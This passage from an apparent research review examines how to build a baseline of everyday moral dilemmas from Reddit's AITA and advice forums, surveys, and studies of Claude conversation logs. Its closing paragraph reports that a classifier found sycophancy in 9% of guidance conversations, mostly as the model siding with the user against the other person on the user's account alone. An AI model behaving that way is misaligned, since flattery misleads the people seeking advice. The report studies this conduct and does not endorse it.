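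Relational omission alone appears in almost a quarter of posts. A post about a housemate who leaves wet clothes in a heap is about what people who share a home owe each other, not loyalty as moral foundations theory defines it, which concerns allegiance to a group. A coder who had only the theory's five foundations would have to file the post under care or fairness, among many posts about quite different things. If a generated set had the same mix of foundations as AITA but no relational omissions, a comparison by foundation would still show a good match.

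The dictionary probably explains part of the weak correlation. Nguyen and colleagues used a different version and found at least one listed word in about 95% of posts, so we learn very little from the presence of one. But they found no moral words in 43% of the shorter comments that decided the verdicts, including one that criticized a boss for firing an employee whose parents had recently died. The researchers thought this comment was plainly about authority and fairness. Human coders who knew the theory would do better, but they would still struggle with posts in which people ask whether it is wrong to feel a certain way, because none of the foundations is about feelings as such.

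### One post under both schemes

A post's topic is distinct from the type of conflict it describes, as one post reprinted by Nguyen and colleagues shows. A student wants to apply for a PhD in aerospace engineering but has only one summer of research experience, and asks in the title whether it would be wrong to "sprinkle in just a few lies". The student is thinking of picking some professors in the department, claiming to have helped with their work, and trusting that nobody will contact them all.

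According to LDA, the four most probable topics are education, school, money and mental health. Lying isn't one of them, and none of the 47 topics is about lying. This is probably because LDA looks for shared vocabulary, and people lie about everything from pets to weddings. (Dishonesty was among the labels that the team had come up with when reading posts by hand, but it didn't survive the switch to LDA.)

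Under the 29-type scheme, the post is a clear case of misrepresentation, which Yudkin and colleagues define as being deliberately dishonest. A coder might add cheating or procedural fairness, since the other applicants are presumably following the rules. None of these labels would show that the post was about a university.

If the student had instead asked whether to report a classmate for inventing research experience, the topics would stay the same but the type would become reporting to authority. If the lies were on a dating profile, only the topic would change, to relationships.

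A generated set could therefore match AITA's mix of topics, with the right number of dilemmas about school, money and roommates, even if every dilemma were about honesty. Sorting the dilemmas by type would reveal this fault, but not the opposite one, in which a set has the right mix of lies, broken promises and rudeness but every story takes place in an office.

Neither scheme records what the student stands to gain. The label "misrepresentation" covers the possible wrong but leaves out the other side of the value conflict, which here is something like ambition. AITA's question encourages this omission because it is about whether the poster did wrong, not what the poster was trying to protect.

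### Forums that ask what to do

On other Reddit forums, people ask "What should I do?" instead of "Was I wrong?", and they bring different problems. In one post on a women's advice forum, someone is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. Nobody has accused this person of anything, so most of the 29 types wouldn't apply, and AITA would be an odd place to post it. The advice format also makes both sides of the conflict easier to see, since each option has something in its favour.

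*Growth First, Care Second?* studies which values collide in 5,728 posts from four forums: 3,095 from r/AskWomenAdvice, 1,760 from r/CareerAdvice, 484 from r/FriendshipAdvice and 389 from r/AskMenAdvice. The researchers gave GPT-4o each dilemma with its two options and asked for the main value behind each option. For one post about moving, it answered "fulfilment" for the city and "stability" for the small town. This produced 2,288 different value names, which the researchers merged in stages into 175 groups, then 33, then four. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's answers and accepted 92%.

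The table shows the pairs of values that met most often in each forum, at the level of 33 groups.

| Rank | Women's advice | Men's advice | Friendship advice | Career advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security and respect | Security and respect | Security and connection | Stability and growth |
| 2 | Security and connection | Security and connection | Security and respect | Security and self-actualization |
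| 3 | Security and commitment | Security and growth | Security and commitment | Stability and self-actualization |
| 4 | Security and stability | Security and commitment | Harmony and security | Stability and advancement |
| 5 | Connection and respect | Security and self-actualization | Harmony and respect | Security and growth |

Someone who built a baseline from the career forum would conclude that everyday conflicts are usually between keeping a safe position and taking a chance to develop. Someone who used the friendship forum instead would conclude that people mostly weigh protecting themselves against staying close to others. Growth isn't in the friendship forum's top five, and respect isn't in the career forum's.

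Combining the forums doesn't solve the problem. The women's forum supplies 54% of the posts, so the combined figures would lean towards it.

The prominence of security also calls for some caution. It appears in 15 of the 20 pairs in the table, perhaps because GPT-4o applied the idea to anything from a steady income to not getting hurt by a friend. In the women's forum, the fourth most common clash is between security and stability, two values that the researchers later merge. GPT-4o also had to name exactly one value per option, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. If someone stayed in a small town for the low rent and to be near a sick father, only one of those reasons would count.

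The choice of forum affected how the models appeared to rank values. The researchers had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in every dilemma, and calculated how often each of the four broad values won against the other three. All three models chose security and stability 6 to 9 percentage points more often in dilemmas from the women's forum than in those from the career forum, and exploration and growth 8 to 10 points less often. A researcher who tested the same models only on career dilemmas would therefore have reported a stronger preference for growth than one who used only dilemmas from the women's forum.

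## How forum posts differ from the conflicts people live through

Some kinds of conflict are more likely than others to end up in a baseline built from Reddit, and statisticians call the resulting distortion *selection bias*. Suppose a 52-year-old man reads his wife's messages while she is asleep, finds nothing suspicious and feels guilty for weeks. His story can enter the baseline only if he uses Reddit, he is willing to tell it, the forum's rules allow it, nobody deletes it and a researcher decides to keep it.

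### Who uses the forum

Reddit's users are younger than the general public. Yudkin and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of them are between 18 and 29. Most are also men. Pew Research Center (2013) found that among American internet users aged 18 to 29, 15% of men and 5% of women used the site. Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, gives more recent estimates: about 64% of users are men, and 97% of posts and comments are in English.

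Most AITA posters seem to be women, although these figures might lead a researcher to expect mainly young men's problems there. Vice's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’* describes an August 2019 survey that more than 15,000 of the forum's users completed. Of these, 63% were women, 77% were between 18 and 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or older. Over 80% were white, 68% lived in North America, and nearly 70% had never married.

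Just over half of these people had never posted or commented, so the survey describes the forum's readers better than the people whose conflicts end up in a baseline. Women may also have been more willing to fill it in. (One respondent gave their gender as "washing machine", so some of the answers need a little caution.)

The evidence about who posts is better. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, searched 456,200 AITA posts for statements of gender and age, such as "F29". They used both a pattern-matching program and a language model, and kept only the users on whom the two agreed. This left 105,376 posters, of whom 69% were women. Half of the posters were born between 1994 and 2002. The median birth year was 1998, so a typical poster was about 22 in 2020.

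These users are only about 15% of everyone who had posted, according to Hou and colleagues' counts. People may be more likely to mention their age and gender when the story is about dating, so the other 85% could differ somewhat. Still, both sources suggest that the forum's users are young and mostly female.

Few 22-year-olds have had to choose a care home for a parent or argue with their siblings over a will. If a generated set contains more of these dilemmas than AITA does, the reason may be that AITA's users are young. The same may be true of dilemmas about work. Hou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort 36,163 posts by who the conflict was with. The model made seven mistakes in a check of 100 posts.

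| Conflict with | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Family | 49.0% |
| Romantic partner | 27.9% |
| Friends | 14.1% |
| People at work or school | 4.7% |
| Strangers | 4.2% |
| Society at large | 0.2% |

If 15% of the dilemmas in a generated set took place at work, that would be three times the forum's share. The model might be generating too many workplace dilemmas, or AITA posters might be too young to have had many of them.

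Weighting can correct some of this, but not much when a group is nearly absent. About half of American adults are 45 or older. If they wrote 3.4% of posts, as their share of the Vice survey would suggest, each of their posts would have to count about 15 times. A few unusual stories could then change the totals for the whole age group.

Weighting can't make AITA representative of people who don't speak English. Yudkin and colleagues suspect that obligations to relatives and friends would be even more prominent in collectivist societies, but they haven't tested this.

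### What the rules send elsewhere

AITA's moderators banned more topics as the forum grew. By 2024, according to Reagle, they didn't allow stories about romance, sex, health, revenge or violence. Romance, sex and health weren't on the list that Nguyen and colleagues gave two years earlier, so a baseline depends partly on which years its posts come from. The moderators also remove posts that ask for advice, even if they ask for a judgment as well.

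People still post about their partners despite the ban on romance. In Yudkin and colleagues' collection, which ends in July 2021, 9.5% of posts with an identifiable relationship mention a boyfriend. The ban probably allows a post about a quarrel with a fiancé over the guest list, but a post asking whether to leave him belongs on another forum.

People can post conflicts that don't fit AITA on many other forums. AITA's founder, Marc Beaulac, created r/AmItheButtface in 2019 for questions about hookups and breakups, and for stories with too little conflict for the main forum. Reagle counts more than twenty related forums with at least a thousand members each. People with relationship problems can go to r/relationship_advice, which has about 12 million members but doesn't allow posts involving anyone under 18. They can ask medical questions on r/AskDocs and legal ones on r/legaladvice.

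A conflict that is missing from AITA may be common on another part of Reddit. If a model writes dilemmas about whether to tell a new partner about an illness, a researcher may find few matches on AITA and conclude that the model writes about illness unusually often. Searching the health and relationship forums would be a fairer test.

The man who read his wife's messages has a different problem with the rules. Since she doesn't know what he did, they haven't had a conflict about it. His story would fit better on r/offmychest, where people share things they can't tell anyone they know.

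### What people tell, and how they tell it

People who post on AITA are unsure whether they did wrong, and not too ashamed to hear the answer. Yudkin and colleagues point out that the posts may therefore leave out acts that are extreme or clearly wrong. Someone who stole from his grandmother, for example, doesn't need to ask strangers whether it was wrong.

Posters also have an audience. In the survey that Vice describes, 39% of users said they visited AITA mainly because the posts were entertaining, and only 2.7% mainly wanted to help the poster. A good story can also spread beyond the forum. Reagle mentions a TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers where a synthetic voice reads Reddit stories, and The New Daily (2024) describes AITA's drama as simple to repackage for social media. This probably favours dramatic conflicts, such as ruined weddings, over minor ones, such as disagreements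 about the dishwasher, but nobody can measure by how much from the posts alone.

The poster then decides how to tell the story. Psychologist Peter Ditto told Vice that people tend to give themselves the benefit of the doubt and that on AITA they convince a lot of readers. Titles often sound damning, and the excuse comes later in the post. One poster asked whether it was wrong to spray the neighbourhood kids with a garden hose, and readers decided that it wasn't.

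How a poster frames the story matters most for studies of blame, but it can also change how a coder classifies the conflict. For example, a husband could ask whether he was wrong to check his wife's phone "after she lied about having lunch with her ex". His story would then be partly about her lie, and a coder might label it as an overreaction as well as a privacy violation. Behavioural overreaction is the second most common type of conflict on AITA, and some of that may be because people naturally defend themselves by starting with what the other person did.

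Many posts describe something done to the poster. In a pilot study, Yudkin and colleagues had 79 students label AITA posts and say who had committed each act. The poster had committed it in 71.5% of cases and had it done to them in 24.5%. A count of broken promises on the forum therefore includes promises that other people broke to the poster. In most generated dilemmas, the main character has to decide what to do, so a researcher should record who did what before comparing forum posts with generated dilemmas.

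### What moderators delete and researchers keep

Most of what disappears from Reddit probably wouldn't be useful in a baseline. 404 Media reports, using Reddit's own figures, that two-thirds of takedowns are for spam and that volunteer moderators make about half of all takedowns. But when AITA's moderators enforce the rules on topics, they remove particular kinds of conflict. Posters also delete stories they regret telling, presumably the more embarrassing ones, and those who used a "throwaway" account, created for a single story, often abandon or delete it.

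Researchers also have less access to Reddit posts than they used to. Yudkin et al. and Hou et al. both got their posts from Pushshift, which archived Reddit. In 2023, Reddit restricted outside access to its data, and Pushshift closed, then reopened only for moderators.

After all this, researchers throw out most or some of the posts that remain. The conditions differ a lot from study to study.

| Study | Posts at the start | Posts kept | Main condition for keeping a post |
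|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkin and colleagues | 509,230 | 369,161 | At least five comments |
| Hou and colleagues | 456,200 | 36,163 | An adult poster who stated gender and age, and a verdict from a commenter whose gender and age were known |

The first condition removes a lot of junk, but it also removes conflicts that few people found worth discussing, which may be the most ordinary ones.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected posts more strictly for *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted difficult cases for three language models to debate, so they chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most from 3,272 AITA posts from the first three months of 2025. They excluded deleted or removed posts and those under 1,000 characters, and cut any edits that posters had added later.

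To measure disagreement, they used *entropy*. If *p*ᵥ is the share of comments that give verdict *v*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log₂ *p*ᵥ

where the sum runs over the five verdicts. (The choice of base 2 affects the size of the numbers but not the ranking.) The entropy is zero when everybody agrees. A post with 95% NTA and 5% YTA scores 0.29, and one with an even split between the two scores 1.

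The formula scores every kind of split the same way. A post with 60% NTA ("not the asshole") verdicts and 40% NAH ("no assholes here") scores 0.97, almost as much as an even split over whether the poster was to blame. But all its commenters think the poster did nothing wrong, and they disagree only about the other person.

As a baseline, the 1,000 posts would underrepresent conflicts on which readers agree, because they were picked for being disputed, which suits a study of debate. The underrepresented conflicts probably include refusals to do what a relative wants, which readers seldom condemn. The selection also depends on who comments. Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to judge a poster of their own gender not at fault, so commenters on a forum with more men might disagree about different posts.

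Even the 3,272 posts may be a small part of what people wrote. Vice reported over 800 new AITA posts a day in 2019, which would make about 72,000 in three months, though the rate may have dropped since then. Sachdeva and van Nuenen say only that these posts were available through Reddit's data service and don't explain why others weren't.

### Asking a cross-section of Americans

The survey by Yudkin and colleagues mentioned earlier helps show how much these filters matter. The researchers asked 550 Americans to describe, in at least 600 characters, a time when they had worried that they were in the wrong. They dropped 40 people whose answers were too short or came from ChatGPT, which left 510. The average age was 39, and there were nearly as many men as women.

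Another 144 people labelled these stories with the 29 types of conflict from the AITA study, and at least three of them read each story. The researchers had predicted a correlation of at least 0.4 between how often each type appeared in these stories and how often it appeared on AITA. The actual correlation was 0.73.

The correlation of 0.73 is a good result for AITA. How common each type was on the forum accounts for about half of the variation in the survey (0.73² is 0.53). The correlation is a bit uncertain because there are only 29 types to compare, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.87. Relational demands, omissions and transgressions were among the top four types in both the forum and the survey.

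But a correlation doesn't measure whether the frequencies themselves match. If every type were twice as common in the survey as on AITA, the correlation would be a perfect 1. It can also be high when one or two types differ greatly between the two sources, as long as the others agree. The most common type was relational transgression on AITA and unintended harm in the survey. The difference was bigger for privacy violation, which appeared in 2.3% of AITA posts but in more than 10% of the survey's stories.

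A gap that large isn't due to chance. In a sample of 510 people, a true frequency of 10% would usually appear as 7% to 13%. The selection steps described above could explain the gap, since people may not want to tell a forum that they read someone's diary, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

One probable reason for the gap is the difference in coding. People labelled the survey's stories, while a classifier labelled nearly all the AITA posts and may have missed privacy violations. In the pilot study, 79 students read posts from a random selection of 300 on AITA. The type they identified least often was telling someone else's secret, at 3.3% of posts, so they must have found privacy violations in at least 3.3% of posts, compared with the classifier's 2.3%. To find out how much of the gap this explains, researchers could have people label a few hundred random AITA posts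 in exactly the same way as the survey's stories.

The wording of the question may matter too. AITA posters are asked for a conflict between people, and usually somebody has already objected to what the poster did. Survey respondents were asked only about a worry, so the man who secretly read his wife's messages could easily have answered, even though he and his wife never argued.

The word "asshole" seems to matter less. Readers of the survey's stories also judged how wrong the writers had been, and across the 29 types their judgments correlated with the forum's votes at 0.68. This suggests that the two questions measure a similar kind of blame, but it isn't evidence that they bring the same episodes to mind.

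Memory may also affect which conflicts people report. AITA posters often write soon after a quarrel, when the other person's disapproval is fresh. People in the survey could choose any episode from their lives, and they may have picked one that still bothered them years later, such as an accidental insult at a funeral. This could be why unintended harm came first in the survey. If so, neither source shows what people most often face in an ordinary week.

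Story length can't explain why privacy violations were more common in the survey. Survey stories were meant to be about 100 words long, while AITA posts average about 400. Shorter stories have less room for several types of conflict, so if anything, privacy violations should have been less common in the survey.

A generated set whose frequencies correlated with AITA's at 0.73 would be about as similar to AITA, on this measure, as a cross-section of Americans is. Requiring a much higher correlation would mean asking the model to imitate Reddit.

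### Catching events as they happen

Researchers can rely less on memory by contacting people during the day. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues sent prompts to the phones of 1,252 adults at random moments, asking whether they had done, been the target of, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. This method resembles that of Brunswik's 1944 study and can pick up incidents too small for people to post about or remember a month later.

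This study doesn't provide a baseline of dilemmas, however, because the researchers sampled moral events. A woman who sees a stranger hand in a lost wallet has witnessed a moral act but hasn't had to decide anything. Conversely, someone might spend the whole hour wondering whether to visit his mother or finish a report for work, and have no act to mention. The researchers also sorted events by moral foundations, which miss much of what people discuss on AITA, so the study's frequencies can't be compared with those of the 29 types.

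Researchers could adapt the method by asking people whether, in the past hour, they had to give up one thing they cared about for another. The answers would reflect the conflicts people live through more closely than any forum can, but collecting them would be expensive, and they would still leave out whatever people don't want to tell a researcher.

### Invented and model-written posts

Some AITA posts describe things that never happened, but it's hard to say how many. In *Carefully Using ‘Big-but-Intimate Data’*, Reagle (2026) lists seven Reddit users whose stories he quotes at length without disguising the source, and he considers one of them a probable hoaxer. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how common fake posts are, but they show that a researcher who reads posts closely can still end up with a doubtful one. Readers of r/AmITheAngel, a forum about AITA, regularly call out posts they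 think are fake.

An invented post by a human affects a baseline mainly by adding drama. Model-written posts, as mentioned earlier, are more damaging.

Published estimates of how many posts are written by AI aren't very solid. Datomancer (2025), a personal blog, put the share of AITA posts that were "potentially" AI-written at 23%. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, reports that Reddit moderators think nearly half of submissions may be written or "enhanced" with AI tools, including the grammar checker Grammarly. A person who runs a true story through Grammarly has still had the conflict, so this figure is weak evidence of how many conflicts are invented. Moderators rely largely on their own judgment, and TechCentral.ie notes that telling human posts from AI ones is imprecise and that false accusations can harm a community.

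Any figure from an automatic detector depends on its error rates. Let *p* be the true share of model-written posts, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. The share of all posts that it flags is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table shows what a flagged share of 23% would mean for three detectors with invented error rates.

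| Model-written posts caught | Human posts flagged by mistake | True share of model-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 37% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

So the same 23% could mean that over a third of posts come from models, or hardly any. A simple way to estimate the false alarms is to run the detector on AITA posts from 2019. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so almost everything the detector flags must be a mistake. It's harder to estimate how many model-written posts the detector misses, because people can ask a model to write casually and add a few typos.

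Reddit uses language models to catch about 25,000 spammy posts or comments a day, according to Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem*. Because this effort targets spam, it may miss a believable made-up story about a sister's wedding that has no link and nothing to sell.

Model-written posts in the baseline can make a generated set look more realistic even though the set hasn't changed. In an earlier (invented) example, 8% of real conflicts concerned an ageing parent, compared with 0.4% of generated dilemmas, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. Suppose that models wrote 23% of the baseline posts, and wrote about ageing parents as rarely as in the generated set. The baseline's share would fall to about 6.3%, and the gap to about 5.9 points. If models wrote half the posts, the gap would be 3.8 points. In general, if a fraction *c* of the baseline comes from models with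 the same habits as the one being checked, every frequency gap shrinks by that fraction.

The assumption about shared habits won't hold exactly. Someone who asks a chatbot for a popular AITA post will probably get more stories about cheating fiancés than a researcher who asks for everyday dilemmas. Artificial posts in the baseline also affect comparisons of frequency more than they affect the search for missing categories. If real people still post about a kind of conflict, it will remain in the baseline however many artificial posts are added, and a researcher can still notice that the generated set has none.

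Surveys can also collect stories written by AI. Yudkin and colleagues caught people using ChatGPT because it had given them identical stories about a birthday party. If the stories had varied more, some might have ended up among the 510.

Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid the problem, but they leave out newer conflicts, such as whether to tell a friend that her wedding speech sounds as if a chatbot wrote it.

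## What analyses of assistant conversations show about values and advice-seeking

Unlike Reddit posters, people who ask a chatbot for advice mostly don't write for an audience. A man who secretly read his wife's messages might never tell a forum, but he could easily tell an assistant. AI companies keep records of these conversations, called *usage logs*. These logs are the most direct source for researchers studying the conflicts people bring to an assistant. But they are private, so nearly everything published about them consists of statistics that a language model compiled.

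### How a company can study conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, does this with a system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. Suppose (this case is invented) that a woman asks Claude whether to give up her job in Leeds to look after her mother, who has had a fall. Clio would process her conversation like this:

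1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so it might write that the user wants advice on leaving a job to care for a parent. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. Another program converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into clusters. It picks a number of central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its summaries and repeats. There can be thousands of clusters.
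3. Clio deletes every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains something private.
6. A model groups the clusters under broader headings, and Anthropic's analysts see the headings, descriptions and counts.

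Tamkin and colleagues had a model score the privacy of the text at several stages for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. After the first summary the figure was about 1.5%, and none of the final descriptions contained any. (A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), is about extracting private information from Clio's output despite these safeguards.)

The rule that nobody reads the conversations has exceptions. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it skips the third and fifth steps, and a few authorized employees can open individual conversations. Reviewers also read 200 conversations to check the summaries.

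Half of those 200 were a random sample, and the summaries were accurate for 93% of them. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations about several subjects, where the model left out some of what the user had asked for. A baseline built from such summaries could therefore miss a conflict that comes up halfway through a conversation about something else.

In a larger test, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. But Claude wrote each conversation to fit one narrow topic, so real conversations are probably harder to sort.

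Cluster titles can also mislead someone who is looking for dilemmas. Tamkin and colleagues found that people writing in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. This finding may say little about a generated set with few dilemmas about ageing parents, because one cluster is titled "Research and develop solutions for aging populations and elderly care", which would suit a student's essay on pensions better than a personal decision about a parent's care.

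Clio was also used to analyse WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One cluster, "Ethics and social behavior analysis", contained discussions of moral dilemmas, but in the published example the user asks why life isn't just a cruel joke. Another user asked why a team in an online game would play ranked matches when the best teams were online. Clio filed this first under advice on gaming strategy and then, at the broadest level, under creating and analysing media and entertainment, so a researcher who counted advice using only the broad headings would miss it.

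Most of what people ask Claude doesn't involve personal conflicts. In a random sample of a million conversations from October 2024, the largest category was developing websites and mobile apps, at over 10%. Researchers studying values or advice therefore have to filter the conversations first, and their choice of filter largely determines what they find.

### The values that Claude expressed

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used this approach to find out which values Claude expresses in conversation. They started with 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans during one week of February 2025. Of these, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

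To remove conversations in which values were unlikely to matter, they had a smaller Claude model place each one on a four-level scale. These are some of the examples in its instructions:

| Level | Example | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | What's the capital of France? | No |
| 2. Mostly objective | Explain how photosynthesis works | No |
| 3. Mostly subjective | What's the best way to scale our database? | Yes |
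| 4. Purely subjective | Should I change careers? | Yes |

The filter kept 308,210 conversations, or 44%. Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and agreed with the filter's decision to keep or drop them in 97.8% of cases. But the filter selects questions without a single correct answer, and many of those involve no conflict between values. For example, the best way to scale a database depends on the company's needs, but few people would call that choice a dilemma.

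Huang and colleagues defined a value as a consideration about what is good or important, as opposed to what is true, that guides how the model arrives at its response. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and list the values the assistant had shown, in one to four words each. The instructions told it to look for places where the assistant:

- endorsed the user's values and helped the user act on them
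- promoted values through its own choices and framing
- raised considerations that the user hadn't mentioned
- redirected a request, which might imply a value.

For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match the role they were promised, the assistant might suggest trying to reshape the role. That would count as "personal agency". If it suggested using the job to learn new skills, that would count as "professional growth".

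The definition also covers much less serious requests. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a shorter product title for some artificial cream puddings. The filter kept the conversation, and the model listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as values.

The model found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. Huang and colleagues clustered them into 266 groups, then 26, then five broad domains, and edited the names by hand.

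| Domain | Share of all value expressions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well and efficiently |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Sound reasoning and knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

The most frequent individual values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

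All of these are values that the assistant expressed, not the values its users held or the values at stake in their problems. The 17.4% for transparency describes how Claude behaves, and Claude can be transparent while it fixes someone's spreadsheet. The figure doesn't measure how often people have to choose between honesty and something else. Comparing it with the more than half of values in DailyDilemmas that fell under truthfulness therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote too much about honesty.

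The results for particular tasks are more useful for studying advice. Huang and colleagues looked for values that came up more often in a task than one would expect from how common the value and the task were overall. They measured this with the adjusted Pearson residual,

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

where *O* is the observed count, *E* is the expected count, *p* is the value's share of the total and *q* is the task's share. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 200 of 10,000 conversations express "healthy boundaries" and 500 are about relationships. If the two were unrelated, we would expect them to coincide in 10 conversations. If they coincide in 60, *r* is about 16. The researchers counted anything above 4.33 as significant, a high bar that allows for testing 3,307 values at once.

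"Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were strongly associated with relationship advice in the real data, and "human agency" with discussions of the ethics of technology. A high residual means that a value is unusually common in that task, not that it is common in absolute terms, so Claude may well have expressed "helpfulness" in more of the relationship conversations than "healthy boundaries".

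Six reviewers checked the lists of values for 80 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, and found that 98.8% of the lists matched their judgment. This was a fairly easy test, because the reviewers were judging whether a finished list was reasonable. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed with each other.

### What users said they valued

Huang and colleagues extracted the users' values separately, with stricter instructions. To protect people's privacy, the model could list only what users stated about their own beliefs, preferences or intentions. In one example, a user is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, and says everyone should come so the family grows closer. The model would list "family bonds" but not a concern for relatives who can't afford the resort, even though the user mentioned the difference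 in cost.

This rule makes the results less useful for studying value conflicts. The reunion is a dilemma because including everyone means giving up comfort or luxury, but only one side is recorded. Someone torn between two values may well state one and only imply the other.

The model identified 2,483 different values among users, but none in 54.9% of the conversations. The most common was authenticity, at 3.8%, followed by efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). Authenticity came up most when users were writing marketing content, writing fiction or preparing career materials. Many of them probably wanted their text to sound genuine, rather than help with being authentic in their own lives.

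### How often Claude supported or resisted users

Huang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify how the assistant responded to each user's values. The table's middle column gives their figures, and the last column shows them recalculated for the 64.3% of conversations in which the model found some value to respond to.

| Response | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share where the user expressed a value |
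|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | – |

(The 64.3% is higher than the 45.1% of conversations in which the other prompt found a stated value, probably because this prompt also counted values that users strongly implied.)

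"Reframing" means the assistant acknowledged the user's concern but added a new perspective or redirected it. It was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships, so people with a real dilemma may often get this response. Strong resistance tended to happen when people asked for something Anthropic's rules forbid, such as help with hacking, so it usually had little to do with dilemmas.

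The reviewers agreed with 90% of these classifications, a lower share than for the values, and found it hardest to tell strong support from mild. When Claude wrote a persuasive social media post for a user, the model often labelled this as strong support for the post's views, although Claude was only doing what the user had asked.

The rates also vary between models. Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of its subjective conversations and strongly resisted them in 9.5%. People used it more for creative and academic writing, which explains part of the difference, but even in creative writing it strongly supported users' values more often than the other models.

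### How often people ask Claude what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a more direct source on people's problems. It began with a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. A classifier then selected conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, with questions like "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

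The classifier found 37,657 such conversations, or 5.9% of the 639,000 that remained after filtering. That is the right total to use because the classifier was applied after the filtering. Anthropic describes the share as roughly 6% of the million, but it is 3.8% of the million.

Anthropic sorted the conversations into nine domains, which covered 98% of them:

| Domain | Share of guidance conversations |
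|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% |
| Professional and career | 26% |
| Relationships | 12% |
| Personal finance | 11% |
| The other five domains together | about 22% |
| Outside the nine domains | about 2% |

The figure for the other five comes from subtraction. They include parenting, legal questions, personal development and spirituality. If all five were equally common, each would make up a little over 4%.

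It isn't clear whether the ninth domain is ethics. Anthropic's text lists it, but ThePrint, an Indian news site, has "consumer" instead. *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (Dogra, 2026) reproduces the labels from Anthropic's chart, which also have "consumer" in place of ethics. Researchers shouldn't cite the study for how often people ask about ethics until Anthropic clarifies this.

Even a reliably measured small share for ethics wouldn't show that moral conflicts are rare, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A nurse's question about whether to report a colleague for stealing drugs might well fall under career, and most of the moral conflicts in the log could be spread across the other domains.

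The guidance conversations look very different in subject from the conflicts on AITA. Careers make up 26% of them, while 4.7% of the AITA posts that Hou and colleagues studied were about people at work or school. A generated set with 15% work dilemmas would seem to have too many compared with the forum and too few compared with Claude's conversations.

Part of this difference comes from what each study counted. Hou and colleagues sorted posts by who the conflict was with, but someone who asks Claude whether to accept a job offer may not be in conflict with anybody. The rest of the difference probably comes from the sources themselves. For instance, AITA doesn't allow stories about health, which is the largest domain in the Claude conversations.

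People also bring Claude practical problems, including the plain money problems that the Yomiuri column underrepresents. Anthropic found questions about credit card debt, immigration, medication doses and infant care. Some users said they turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

Some requests for guidance involve no value conflict. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take wants the correct answer, while someone who asks whether to stop taking it because it makes her too drowsy to play with her children is weighing one value against another. Both requests would count under health, so the 27% share of advice-seeking can't be used directly as a share of dilemmas.

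Much of the study is about *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with users or praise them too much. A classifier found it in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In one common form, the model agreed that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. Usage logs are therefore one-sided in the same way as letters and forum posts. They may be even more so if users who are told they are right go on to describe the quarrel more harshly.

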